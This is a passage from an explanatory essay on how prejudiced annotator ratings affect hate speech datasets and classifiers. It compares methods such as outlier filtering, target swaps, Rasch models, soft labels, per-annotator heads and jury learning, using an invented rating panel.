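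Two proposals from 2026 try to sort disagreements by their cause. One of them, *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), separates ambiguous texts from what it calls polyphonic ones. A text is ambiguous when the reader lacks information, such as whether a threat refers to a woman or a dog. It is polyphonic when its meaning is clear but several judgements of it are valid. The paper's example is "I hate boomers", where people differ over whether an age group can be a target of hate speech. Readers need more context to judge an ambiguous text, but when a text is polyphonic, their different views should be recorded.

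They call a text "monophonic" when only one judgement of it is valid, and their example is an overt demand to exclude a group from society. But they also describe monophonic texts as those on which people are unanimous, and these definitions conflict as soon as one prejudiced annotator dissents. The invented post about Black doctors is polyphonic by vote count, and monophonic only if someone has already ruled the three 1s invalid. The distinction is useful for finding posts that need context, but applying it requires first deciding which opinions are legitimate.

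Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, instead look for faults in the labelling scheme. They break each category into yes-or-no criteria and have several annotators answer each one. If the votes on a criterion are often split, its wording may be unclear. If criteria from different categories often apply to the same text, the categories may overlap. In a trial on sales documents, nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. The trial didn't involve hate speech. Rair and colleagues acknowledge that a split vote can also reflect legitimate differences, but it could equally reflect prejudice. If some annotators refuse to accept that a post demeans Black people and others disagree with them, the criterion looks unclear even when its wording is clear.

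Explicit criteria help to locate a disagreement. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) divides hate speech into ten questions, including whether a text targets a protected group, expresses hostility towards it, dehumanises it or calls for discrimination. The post about Black doctors clearly targets a protected group and doesn't call for violence. The dispute is about whether a stated dislike of Black doctors counts as hostility or as support for discrimination. An annotator who denies that the post is about a racial group is plainly wrong.

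In their system, a language model answers the ten questions, and a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no branches, turns the answers into a verdict. The system was less accurate than conventional classifiers on the kind of data it was trained on, but its performance held up better on other datasets. Although the model replaces annotators in answering the questions, annotators still influence the verdict, because the tree learns from existing human labels how to combine the answers. If most of those labels classify contempt for Black doctors as not hateful, the tree can learn to do the same, even when the language model has answered all ten questions correctly.

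## Can prejudiced ratings be told apart from other dissent?

A supervisor can correct a prejudiced rating as a mistake when annotators apply a written rule, but has no rule to check ratings against when annotators give their own opinions. The supervisor could instead remove outliers, the annotators whose ratings are unusually far from the average.

On the invented panel, that would remove the Black annotators first. Their 5s are 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, while the prejudiced annotators' 1s are 1.1, so a cut-off of 1.5 would remove only the two Black annotators. A cut-off of 1 would remove the prejudiced annotators too. Statisticians often measure distance from the median instead, because a few extreme values barely move it, but here that would make the Black annotators stand out even more. The median is 2, so their 5s are three points away and the 1s are only one.

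No cut-off solves this, because the 5s are further from the middle than the 1s. The developer also needs to know either how the same annotators rate other posts or why they chose their ratings.

### Control items and repeated posts

Control items are texts with agreed answers that developers mix in with the rest. A control item such as "Women should be killed" will expose someone who clicks at random or has misread the scale. A prejudiced annotator will usually pass, because hardly anyone disputes that the sentence is toxic. A developer could turn the post about Black doctors into a control item, with "toxic" as the required answer. Prejudiced annotators would then fail, but so would anyone who gave a low rating on principle, and the dataset would no longer be a survey of opinion.

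Control items are easier to defend when they test facts. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test. Annotators also recorded which groups each comment targeted, and the corpus's makers removed those who too often failed to name a group in comments known to target one. The test is fair because annotators can pass it whatever they think of the comment, but someone who knows whom a comment attacks and doesn't mind will pass too.

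In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend practice rounds and small pilot studies to find out whether disagreement comes from mistakes, unclear instructions or personal judgment. They would correct the mistakes and clarify the instructions but keep the differences in judgment, at least for tasks such as identifying sexist language. This approach would also keep prejudiced ratings, since they are personal judgments.

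They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. In a study they cite, researchers classifying violence on television agreed closely, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series.

Showing annotators the same post again weeks later catches carelessness but not consistent prejudice, and even a changed rating doesn't always mean carelessness. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that long periods of distressing work may change annotators' preferences. If a whole team works under the same conditions, its members' preferences could change together, and they would still agree with one another. This is still a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study to test it.

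### The same insult with another target

A developer can test whether an annotator applies a different standard to posts about one group by changing only the group named in a post. For example, "black doctors" in "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" can be changed to "white doctors" or "Christian doctors." The developer shows the versions on different days, among unrelated posts, so that annotators are less likely to notice the comparison. White and Crandall used a similar swap, in which the same insults targeted either Black people or coworkers.

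An annotator who consistently gives the anti-Black version of a post a 1 and the anti-white version a 4 has a selective standard. A single pair is weak evidence, because people's ratings vary even when posts are equally bad. Suppose an annotator's ratings of equally bad posts have a standard deviation of 0.8 points (an invented figure). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of one point, the developer would need ten to twelve pairs from that annotator. For a crowd worker who labels only 20 or 30 posts, those pairs would take up most or all of the work.

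Some posts also change meaning after a swap. "Where is white history month?" becomes a question about Black History Month, which exists. Even the post about doctors changes slightly when the doctors are white, because white doctors in the United States don't have the same history of patients refusing their care over race. An annotator who rates that version as less toxic may have this difference in mind. So a swap can show that an annotator treats two groups differently, but not that the groups should be treated alike.

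### Asking for reasons

A developer can also ask annotators why they chose a rating. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) offers a more structured way to ask, with questions about three things people consider when they judge hate speech: the content, the target and the impact. The paper identified eight such considerations after interviews with seven researchers who had experienced or studied online hate speech.

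Such questions could help explain a rating of 1 for the white history month post. An annotator who answers that the post isn't about any group has probably missed its point. One who answers that it demeans Black people but isn't toxic is using a narrow definition of toxicity. A hostile annotator can give either answer, though, and may sincerely believe it. Asking annotators to highlight the words that decided their rating helps even less with low ratings, since someone who finds nothing toxic has nothing to highlight.

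Ignorance is the easiest cause to test for, because a developer can remove it and see whether the rating changes. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes how known slurs were underlined for annotators of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. When annotators moved the mouse over one, a note told them which group it might insult. The feature covers only words in a dictionary, so it would not help with the white history month post. Annotators also skipped most of the questions about a comment if they thought it mentioned no identity group, so when they missed a coded attack, the result was often missing data instead of a low rating.

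### Separating a lenient annotator from a selective one

Few datasets contain matched pairs of posts, but many contain each annotator's ratings of different posts, which an item response model can use. These models are used for exams, where a mark depends on the student's ability, the difficulty of the question and the strictness of the examiner. In hate speech research, the comment takes the place of the student and the annotator takes the place of the examiner.

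Kennedy and colleagues designed the Measuring Hate Speech corpus for this kind of model. In 2019 they recruited 11,143 crowd workers in the United States to label 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Workers answered ten questions about each comment they labelled, covering topics such as disrespect, insult, dehumanisation, violence and genocide, and including one on whether the comment was hate speech overall.

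Each worker labelled 26 comments. Twenty of these went to only about four workers each, while the other six came from a small reference set that hundreds of workers labelled. This overlap links all the workers. Without it, nobody could tell whether a worker who gave low ratings was lenient or had received milder comments.

The model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is a single equation:

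log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability that an annotator chooses a given answer, such as "strongly agree", and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next milder one, such as "agree". The left side is therefore the log of the odds that the annotator goes one step further up the scale. Four quantities determine it:

- θ is the hatefulness of the comment.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. It is high for genocide, because few comments call for that.
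- α is the annotator's severity. The name is confusing, because a higher value means that the annotator is *less* likely to choose a more hateful answer.
- τ_k is the extra difficulty of moving from the milder answer to answer k.

Software estimates all of these at once by finding the values that best fit the whole set of ratings. The hatefulness score then adjusts for how strict the comment's annotators are. Middling ratings from four lenient annotators give a comment a higher score than the same ratings from four strict ones.

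Under this model, a strict annotator and a lenient one should disagree, so Kennedy and colleagues don't require annotators to agree, only to use the scale consistently. Sachdeva and colleagues report that the corpus's makers removed annotators whose answers were much more or much less erratic than the model predicts. They also removed those who worked too fast or had extreme severity, among others, which left 8,472 annotators. None of these criteria concerned attitudes or politics.

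However, severity is one number per annotator that applies to every comment, so it can't describe an annotator who is lenient about only one group. Suppose, for example, that annotators label 40 equally hateful posts as hateful or not. Half of the posts attack Black people and half attack other groups.

| Annotator (invented) | Posts attacking Black people called hateful | Other posts called hateful | Severity for posts attacking Black people | Severity for other posts |
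| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient about everything | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Lenient about one group | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Especially alert to one group | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | −1.1 | 0 |

The average annotator calls 15 of 20 posts hateful, or odds of 3 to 1. The generally lenient annotator's odds are 1 to 1, a third of the average. This annotator's severity is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

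The annotator who is lenient about one group also calls 20 of the 40 posts hateful. A model with a single severity for each annotator would therefore give this one 1.1 as well and predict 10 hateful labels in each half. In fact, the annotator calls 5 posts hateful in the half that attacks Black people and 15 in the other half. Psychometricians call such a gap differential item functioning, or differential rater functioning when they are studying raters. Someone's ratings for one target are harsher or milder than their general severity predicts. When the developer estimates severity separately for each half, the estimates differ by 2.2, so the odds that this annotator calls a post hateful are one-ninth as high in the half that attacks Black people as in the other.

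The annotator in the last row also shows differential functioning, but in the other direction. This could be a Black annotator who recognises insults that others miss. The statistic doesn't show which of the two annotators judges the posts correctly.

The amount of data matters as much here as for swaps. With 20 posts in each half, the difference of 2.2 is three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With four posts in each half and the same proportions, the difference would be only 1.3 times its standard error, which is too little to support an accusation.

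### Differential functioning among real annotators

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) applied this method to the corpus in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*. They estimated the severity of 4,276 Black and white annotators twice, once from comments targeting Black people and once from comments targeting white people. For the typical Black annotator, the odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when it was white. For the typical white annotator, the odds were almost equal (0.97 times as high).

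Annotators in both groups varied widely around these medians. Many in each group were more alert to attacks on Black people, and many were more alert to attacks on white people. Liberals, women, non-religious people and queer people also tended to be more sensitive to attacks on Black people than conservatives, men, Christians and straight people were.

When Sachdeva and colleagues tested annotators individually, most showed no significant lean. This is weak evidence that most had none, because the published totals imply that annotators rated, on average, fewer than five comments targeting Black people and fewer than two targeting white people. Each comment came with up to ten answers, which adds some information, but answers about the same comment aren't independent. The researchers also looked separately at annotators whose lean passed a 10% significance threshold, which could flag about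 430 of the 4,276 by chance alone. Among those flagged, white annotators were considerably less sensitive than Black annotators to attacks on Black people, and Black annotators were less sensitive to attacks on white people.

In a further analysis covering eight racial categories, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were all significantly more likely to see hate in comments about their own group. Sachdeva and colleagues call these tendencies "sensitivities" rather than biases, because nobody has a correct answer to compare the ratings with. But they welcome sensitivity that protects marginalised groups, reject sensitivity that supports white supremacy, and suggest helping the majority's annotators become as sensitive as minority annotators. These judgments may be good, but they come from the researchers' views about history and lived experience, not from the model.

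*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), an earlier version of the study by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, describes a similar method, which fits a separate Rasch model to the posts about each of eight groups and so gives every annotator eight scores. Each score is based on seven yes-or-no labels, so its margin of error is at least 1.5 on the scale used in the invented case. Such scores are useful for finding patterns across hundreds of annotators but not for judging one of them.

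Item response models also can't detect a prejudice that all the annotators share, however much data they have, because they measure each annotator against the others. If every annotator were lenient about attacks on Black people, the model would fit equally well by giving those comments lower hatefulness scores, and nobody would show differential functioning. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can agree on a biased assessment. This is a real risk for this corpus, since over 80% of its annotators were white. They at first described severity as an annotator's "first-order bias" and said that their method eliminates it. The shorter version of their paper calls it the annotator's "perspective", which is a better term because measured severity depends on who else was on the panel.

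### Screening annotators by attitude or politics

If ratings reveal so little about individuals, a developer might instead survey people's attitudes before hiring them. Sap et al. and Jiang et al. used such surveys for research, not to exclude anyone. However, Sap et al. did select annotators by race and politics for their second study.

Screening annotators with a questionnaire would produce many errors, even apart from the dispute over what these scales measure. In Sap and colleagues' first study, racist beliefs had a correlation of −0.51 with average offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts. Suppose both followed a normal distribution, an assumption that favors the questionnaire because most real scores were bunched near the bottom. If a developer excluded the 10% of annotators with the highest racist-beliefs scores, only about a third of those excluded would be among the 10% who gave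 the lowest ratings. The developer would still hire the other two thirds of these most lenient annotators.

Candidates would also have a reason to lie, and they could easily guess the approved response to a statement that racial minorities are too demanding. Once workers learn that the wrong answer disqualifies them from paid work, the test will mostly exclude prejudiced people who answer honestly. Sap and colleagues' annotators had less reason to hide their views, so the correlation of −0.51 may overstate how well a screening test would work.

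The questions are also intrusive. European Union law gives special protection to personal data about political opinions and racial origin, and a leaked file of workers' racism scores could seriously harm those workers. Annotators for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus were asked about race, religion and politics only after the labelling and could leave the answers blank, and their data was anonymised. Those precautions suit research, but a hiring test has to link the answers to a particular person.

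Screening by politics alone would be simpler but less accurate, and would exclude many conservatives who judge anti-Black posts much as liberals do. Demographic data, which many developers already have, are a worse substitute, since race was only weakly related to racist beliefs among Sap and colleagues' annotators. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) analysed 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They found that the wording associated with high hate scores differed somewhat between white and other annotators, but these differences explained only 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the pattern common to both groups and any overall difference between them. They call the split between white and other annotators a coarse proxy for social position and warn against using their results to characterise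 individuals. Inferring one annotator's judgment from a group's average is known as the ecological fallacy.

Developers can use demographic data to check whether a panel includes members of the groups attacked in the posts, but not to determine which white annotators, if any, hold prejudiced views.

### A selective standard is not a motive

Target swaps and differential functioning are the only tests here that can show that an annotator applies a different standard to one group. They can show that the two Black annotators on the invented panel are not erratic, and they can distinguish someone who is lenient about everything from someone who is lenient only about attacks on Black people. However, they cannot distinguish an annotator who despises every group equally from one who sincerely believes in very broad tolerance.

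Hostility can lead a rater to apply a selective standard, but so can the belief that racism requires social power, or knowing one group's history and not another's. Language models can show the same pattern, though no one suspects them of contempt. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate up to 5,990 comments from the corpus and measured differential functioning for 14 targeted groups. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant lean. All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their general severity predicted, while most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. A developer would look for the cause in the models' training, not in a dislike of gay people. A person's ratings don't show the cause of a lean either.

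Sachdeva and colleagues recommend examining a flagged annotator's ratings in detail before deciding whether to intervene. A conversation with the annotator might reveal that they didn't recognize a slur. But if their ratings stay low after someone explains the slur, the developer still can't tell whether the ratings reflect hostility or principle.

In practice, a developer can investigate individual annotators only if they label many posts. A contractor who rates thousands of posts provides enough evidence to establish a selective standard, but 26 ratings from a crowd worker are too few. With so few ratings per person, the developer can estimate how a group of annotators leans but has no sound basis for deciding that a particular rating of 1 came from prejudice.

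## What do models that preserve disagreement do with prejudiced ratings?

A developer can seldom show that a particular rating of 1 came from prejudice, so prejudiced ratings usually stay in the dataset and a classifier learns from them. The classifier can use them to predict how annotators would disagree, for example that three in ten would call the post about Black doctors harmless. Those three ratings can also affect whether the classifier labels the post toxic.

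The invented panel's ratings were 5 and 5 from the Black annotators, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2 from five others, and 1, 1 and 1 from the prejudiced annotators. Suppose that a rating of 3 or more counts as toxic. In a majority vote, the prejudiced annotators help to outvote the Black annotators, and the comment is labeled "not toxic". A classifier trained on that label doesn't represent any individual annotator's view, and the label hides the dispute. Methods that preserve disagreement are meant to represent the views of all annotators, but they differ in what they use those views to decide. To compare these methods, suppose also that each model learns the panel's ratings perfectly.

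### Soft labels

A soft-label classifier learns to predict how annotators' labels are distributed. Training usually minimises a quantity called cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ q_k log p_k

Here q_k is the share of annotators who chose label k, and p_k is the share the classifier predicts. The loss is smallest when the two match. With only two labels, the target for the invented post is 40% toxic and 60% not toxic. Without the three ratings of 1, the target would be 57% toxic.

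The target doesn't record whose ratings went into it, so nobody can use the trained classifier to find out what it would have predicted without a particular annotator's ratings. Repeating the post in the training data once for each rating doesn't help, because with this loss the classifier learns the same 40%.

A website still has to decide whether to remove a post that scores 40%. If it removes only posts that score above 50%, it reproduces the majority vote, and the 1s keep the post up. If it removes everything above 30%, the post comes down with or without the 1s. But the lower cut-off gives more influence to every minority of annotators that calls posts toxic, including prejudiced ones. If four annotators in ten took offence at African American English, as conservatives were more inclined to do in Sap and colleagues' second study, they could get a harmless post removed.

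Xu and Jurgens describe an early use of soft labels by Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), who trained a model to predict both the single agreed label and the distribution of annotators' labels. Learning the distribution made the model less confident about ambiguous texts, but a prejudiced minority of annotators can also make a model less confident about a clear one.

Models score better on the usual tests when they reproduce prejudiced ratings. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third Learning with Disagreements competition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. In one task, teams predicted the distribution of labels. For yes-or-no labels, the organisers scored these predictions by Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between predicted and actual shares, so lower is better. For the invented post, a model that predicted 40% toxic,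 the panel's actual share, would get a perfect score of 0, while one that predicted 57%, the share without the prejudiced annotators, would score 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 2.

The other task was to predict each annotator's own label. A model that predicted "toxic" for the three prejudiced annotators would get 30% of the panel's labels wrong. This is a reasonable way to score predictions of what people will say, but a good score doesn't show that anyone should base decisions on those predictions.

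*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) was devoted to subjective tasks, including hate speech and misogyny. The 2025 datasets instead covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference, so the results are only indirectly relevant to toxicity, but the entries show where the methods are going. Two teams gave a language model examples of each annotator's past labels, had it predict that annotator's next label, and built the soft label from those predictions. Another team's model improved most when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity, though the team warned against relying on them. Predicting individual labels first has an advantage over training directly on a soft label, because someone can still change which annotators count before combining the predictions.

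### One output for each annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a classifier that keeps annotators apart. A shared part, the language model BERT, turns each post into a list of numbers. Each annotator then has a separate final layer, called a head, which learns to predict that annotator's labels from those numbers. The training loss is a sum over all the labels that exist:

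loss = Σ_i Σ_j ℓ(y_ij, p_j(x_i))

Here y_ij is annotator j's label for post i, p_j(x_i) is the prediction of that annotator's head, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. The sum for each post includes only the annotators who labeled it. For a new post, every head predicts a label, and the majority label is the final prediction.

The invented panel would produce ten heads. Three would learn to call posts like the one about Black doctors harmless, without overwriting what the Black annotators' heads had learned. Then all ten would vote, and the result would again be six to four for "not toxic". The difference is that the developer could now leave three heads out of the vote and get four to three for "toxic" without retraining anything. (The excluded annotators would keep a little influence, because their labels also helped to train the shared part.)

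Voting by heads also changes how an annotator's prejudice affects the final labels. Davani and colleagues used the Gab dataset, in which about three of the 18 annotators labelled each post. Suppose three of the 18 were prejudiced. If each post went to three annotators at random, the prejudiced ones would form a majority on about 6% of posts and decide those labels. When all 18 heads vote, the three heads that model the prejudiced annotators can't form a majority alone, but they vote on every post, including those their annotators never read.

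Measured against the majority label, the model with heads scored slightly higher than an ordinary classifier on F1 (59.5 against 57.3), which combines precision and recall. The majority of annotators agreed with 59% of its hate flags (precision), compared with 50% for the ordinary classifier. But it caught only 60% of the posts that the majority had called hate (recall), while the ordinary classifier caught 69%, so the people those posts attack might reasonably prefer the ordinary classifier.

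In one case, every annotator who labelled "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hate, but only 8 of the 18 heads predicted hate, so the final label was "not hate". Davani and colleagues chose this example to show how the two models differ, so we can't infer from it how common such errors are.

A model with a separate head for each annotator also needs annotators who label a lot. On a second dataset, of emotion labels, this model beat the ordinary classifier on only two of six emotions. Many annotators had labelled too little, and some heads had no positive examples. When the researchers kept only annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the model did better than the classifier on four of the six emotions, though the ranges still largely overlapped. A crowd worker who labels 20 or 30 posts would be a poor candidate for a head.

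*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one output for each group, which requires fewer outputs than training one for each annotator. It reports better results than either that approach or majority labels. The three prejudiced annotators might end up in one group, but that group could also include people who are lenient on principle.

Davani and colleagues' model succeeded most clearly at estimating uncertainty. The variance of its heads' predictions tracked annotators' actual disagreement better than standard measures of a classifier's confidence did. The variance averaged 0.17 when the final label was wrong and 0.05 when it was right, out of a maximum of 0.25. Davani and colleagues suggest sending posts with high variance to a human moderator.

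Heads trained on prejudiced ratings can distort this measure too. With seven votes for "toxic" and three prejudiced votes against, the variance is 0.21, but it would be zero without those three. They can't keep the post up by themselves, but they can move it from automatic removal into a review queue.

### Choosing a jury

In jury learning, the user decides whose predicted ratings count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, borrowed the idea from software that recommends films. Their model combines information about the comment, the annotator and the annotator's social groups, and predicts how each person in the dataset would rate the comment. The user then fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by race, gender, politics or other recorded characteristics, or by picking individuals. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description and computes:

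verdict = median over juries of (1/n) Σ ŷ_j

Here n is the number of seats and ŷ_j is the predicted rating of juror j. The median keeps a few unusual draws from determining the result.

The invented panel is too small for a jury of twelve, but it can fill one of four. The table counts every possible draw.

| Who may sit on the jury of four | Juries whose average is 3 or more |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone on the panel | 33% |
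| Anyone except the three prejudiced annotators | 80% |
| Both Black annotators and any two others | 100% |
| All three prejudiced annotators and any one other | 0% |

Excluding the prejudiced annotators changes the median verdict from "not toxic" to "toxic". Reserving two seats for the Black annotators does the same, without anyone having to find out who is prejudiced. The prejudiced annotators can still sit on that jury, and the model still predicts their ratings correctly, but they can't change the verdict on this post.

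Gordon and colleagues warn of the danger shown in the last row: a user who selects racist jurors, deliberately or not, will get a racist model. A user could easily do this by accident, because their dataset records annotators' race and politics but not their racial attitudes. For example, someone who reserves six seats for white jurors can't specify that those jurors be unprejudiced.

The researchers tested the method on 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five annotators. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes the same prediction for every annotator. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given annotators' groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81, so information about individuals accounted for much of the improvement. This is a desirable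 result if prejudice varies mostly within groups, as it did among Sap and colleagues' annotators.

Eighteen moderators of online communities also designed juries, and the analysis covered 16 of them. These moderators gave non-white people 2.9 times their share in the original data. Most gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments attacked. Only one described reducing the seats of groups that might harm minorities, and the share of conservatives didn't change significantly. On average, the new juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the annotators.

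A user can also ask for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If all ten annotators sat as the jury, replacing one of the 1s with another 5 would raise the average from 2.6 to 3.0. A moderator who saw this would know that the verdict depended on one juror, which an ordinary classifier does not show.

Gordon and colleagues worry that a platform could use its jury to deny responsibility for what the classifier removes. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that the people affected can contest it, much as American lawyers can object when a juror is removed on improper grounds.

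### Asking the targeted group

The user who chooses whose ratings count may also be prejudiced, or may not recognise whom a comment attacks. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) therefore replaces that choice with a rule. One model predicts which group a text targets. A second predicts how annotators from that group would rate it, and the system flags the text if their predicted ratings differ from the majority's.

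The second model learns from every annotator. It receives the text with a short description of the reader, such as age, race, politics and whether they consider toxic posts a problem. Training minimises the squared error:

loss = Σ (r_ij − f(x_i, d_j))²

Here r_ij is annotator j's rating of text i, d_j is the description of annotator j, and f is the model's prediction. The model always predicts the same rating of a text for two annotators with the same description, and squared error pulls that prediction towards the average of their ratings. Suppose the eight annotators on the invented panel who aren't Black all had the same description. The model would predict 2.0 for each of them. Without the three prejudiced annotators, it would predict 2.6. Their ratings would lower the prediction for everyone with that description, instead of being represented as a separate opinion.

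None of this affects the result for the post about Black doctors, provided that the first model correctly identifies Black people as the target. The system then uses only the predictions for the two Black annotators, which average 5, and flags the post. It excludes the other annotators because the post doesn't attack them, whether or not they are prejudiced, so it drops the 4 and the 3 from annotators who also found the post toxic along with the three 1s.

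The rule depends on naming the right group. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, the first model named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least partly the right ones for 81%. When it missed a group, the text was most often about race. Coded posts could be especially difficult. "Where is white history month?" mentions only white people, so the model might identify them as the target and use white annotators' ratings. If all eight of the others on the invented panel were white, the prejudiced three would make up more than a third of the annotators used.

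When the whole system predicted the average rating of targeted-group members, it was off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. The researchers warn, however, that predicted opinions can't replace recruiting members of the group, and that a group doesn't have one opinion. Their model also predicts how much the group's members disagree. They propose sending flagged texts to human moderators or collecting more ratings from the community, so that the targeted group's predicted view doesn't have to decide the case alone.

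The most useful fact about annotators was whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. Among Sap and colleagues' annotators, a similar belief, that hate speech does harm, had a strong negative correlation with racist beliefs. The survey answer may therefore give the model some information about annotators' prejudice, even though nobody asked them about it.

### The HateXplain test

Newer evidence suggests that none of this makes disputed posts easy to classify. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, June 2026) compared three ways of training BERT on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal.

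| Result | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per annotator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong between hate and offensive | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The researchers conclude that changing the training method can't repair unreliable labels, and that projects instead have to change how they recruit annotators and ask them questions. The confidence figures support part of this. The classifier trained on majority labels was wrong with considerable confidence, while the multi-head classifier was at least unsure.

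The accuracy figures are weaker evidence because they measure agreement with the majority label. After a two-to-one split, a randomly chosen annotator matches that label only 67% of the time, so 58% is closer to human performance than it looks. The version with heads also averaged its predictions for 106 annotators, most of whom had never seen the post. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide minority views. They attribute the averaging to Davani and colleagues, who instead took a majority vote of the heads.

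Their main finding is that annotators divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 42.6% of the disputed test posts. The statistical test they report with it shows that posts in some categories cause more disagreement than posts in others, but it doesn't test whether 42.6% is more than one would expect. Their counts for the three categories also add up to 1,924 posts, although they put the test set at 1,892.

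Annotators in this dataset also highlighted the words that had decided their label, which gives an unusual clue about why they disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of annotators who chose different labels on posts disputed between hate and offence. In 58% of these pairs, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Some pairs marked exactly the same words. Careless annotators would be unlikely to overlap this much, so these people seem to have noticed the same thing and judged it differently.

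With three annotators per post and no information about any of them, the study can't show whether the lenient annotator was prejudiced or had a stricter definition of hate, and it can't fully rule out mistakes. The 42.6% is also the wrong place to look for the most prejudiced ratings, because it excludes every post that anyone called "normal". An annotator who gives the post about Black doctors a 1 would probably choose that label.

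### Whose views the models predict well

A model may not learn a view even if the dataset preserves it. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (October 2026), Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, including several on hate speech and toxicity. For each annotator, they measured how often other people rated the same text differently and how badly the algorithms predicted that annotator's remaining ratings.

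Predictions were less accurate for annotators who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5% of the square of the scale's range. On a five-point scale, that would raise a typical error from 1 point to about 1.2. The number of ratings an annotator had supplied made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. The study is correlational, so it can't show what would happen if outvoted annotators rated more texts.

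On the invented post, the measure puts the Black annotators further from the rest than the prejudiced ones. Each Black annotator's rating differed from those of eight of the nine other annotators, while each prejudiced annotator's differed from only seven, because the three prejudiced annotators agreed with one another. If this happened across many posts, a model would probably predict the prejudiced annotators better than the people the posts attack, because more annotators would share the prejudice than the targeted group's view. Lowmanstone and colleagues didn't examine annotators' race or attitudes, so this is an inference from the general pattern.

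One likely reason is that the models share what they learn between annotators. According to Xu and Jurgens, the most successful methods do this instead of treating each annotator separately. This helps when an annotator has labelled few examples, but it can also pull predictions for an unusual annotator towards everyone else's. A jury with two seats reserved for Black annotators represents their views only if the model can predict what those annotators would say.

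### Who decides what counts

The methods differ in who can reduce the influence of the three 1s after training.

| Method | Weight of the three 1s in the verdict | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft label | 30% of the target | The developer, by retraining |
| One head per annotator | Three votes in ten | The developer, by changing the voting rule |
| Jury learning | Anything from none to a controlling share | Whoever fills the seats |
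| Targeted group's predicted ratings | None, if the model names the right group | The developer who writes the rule |

Soft labels are the only method where representing an annotator's view also lets it influence the decision. The other methods can model a view without counting it in the decision. But a developer who trains separate heads and then takes a simple majority of them has only postponed the choice between annotators, because every view still counts equally, as it did before.

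Changing the voting rule won't necessarily help. Davani and colleagues suggest that a final step could weight annotators by their estimated trustworthiness. According to Xu and Jurgens, many such methods assume that each text has one true label and treat disagreement as a sign of unreliability. Like a filter for outliers, this weighting could therefore penalise the Black annotators more than the prejudiced ones.

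When a model has a separate head to predict each annotator's ratings, a developer can test each head on thousands of matched pairs of posts that differ only in the group they attack, more than a crowd worker could rate. If a head rates insults as harmless only when they target Black people, it has a selective standard, and the developer could stop counting its predictions on such posts. The result wouldn't justify calling the annotator prejudiced, because the head may have learned too little about them to represent them fairly. It might still justify excluding the head's predictions, which doesn't require a judgment about the annotator.

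The test would also flag a head that is especially sensitive to attacks on Black people, so the developer would still have to decide which selective standards to exclude.

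## What happens when prejudiced ratings enter preference data for language models?

A classifier can predict each annotator's label separately, so a developer can later leave out some annotators' predictions. A standard reward model gives each response a single score, learned from all the annotators' choices. How much a prejudiced minority changes that score depends on the formula that turns choices into scores.

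### From votes to a penalty

Suppose again that a user asks for a joke about doctors. Response A repeats the demeaning claim about Black doctors, and response B makes fun of doctors' handwriting instead. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that an annotator prefers B:

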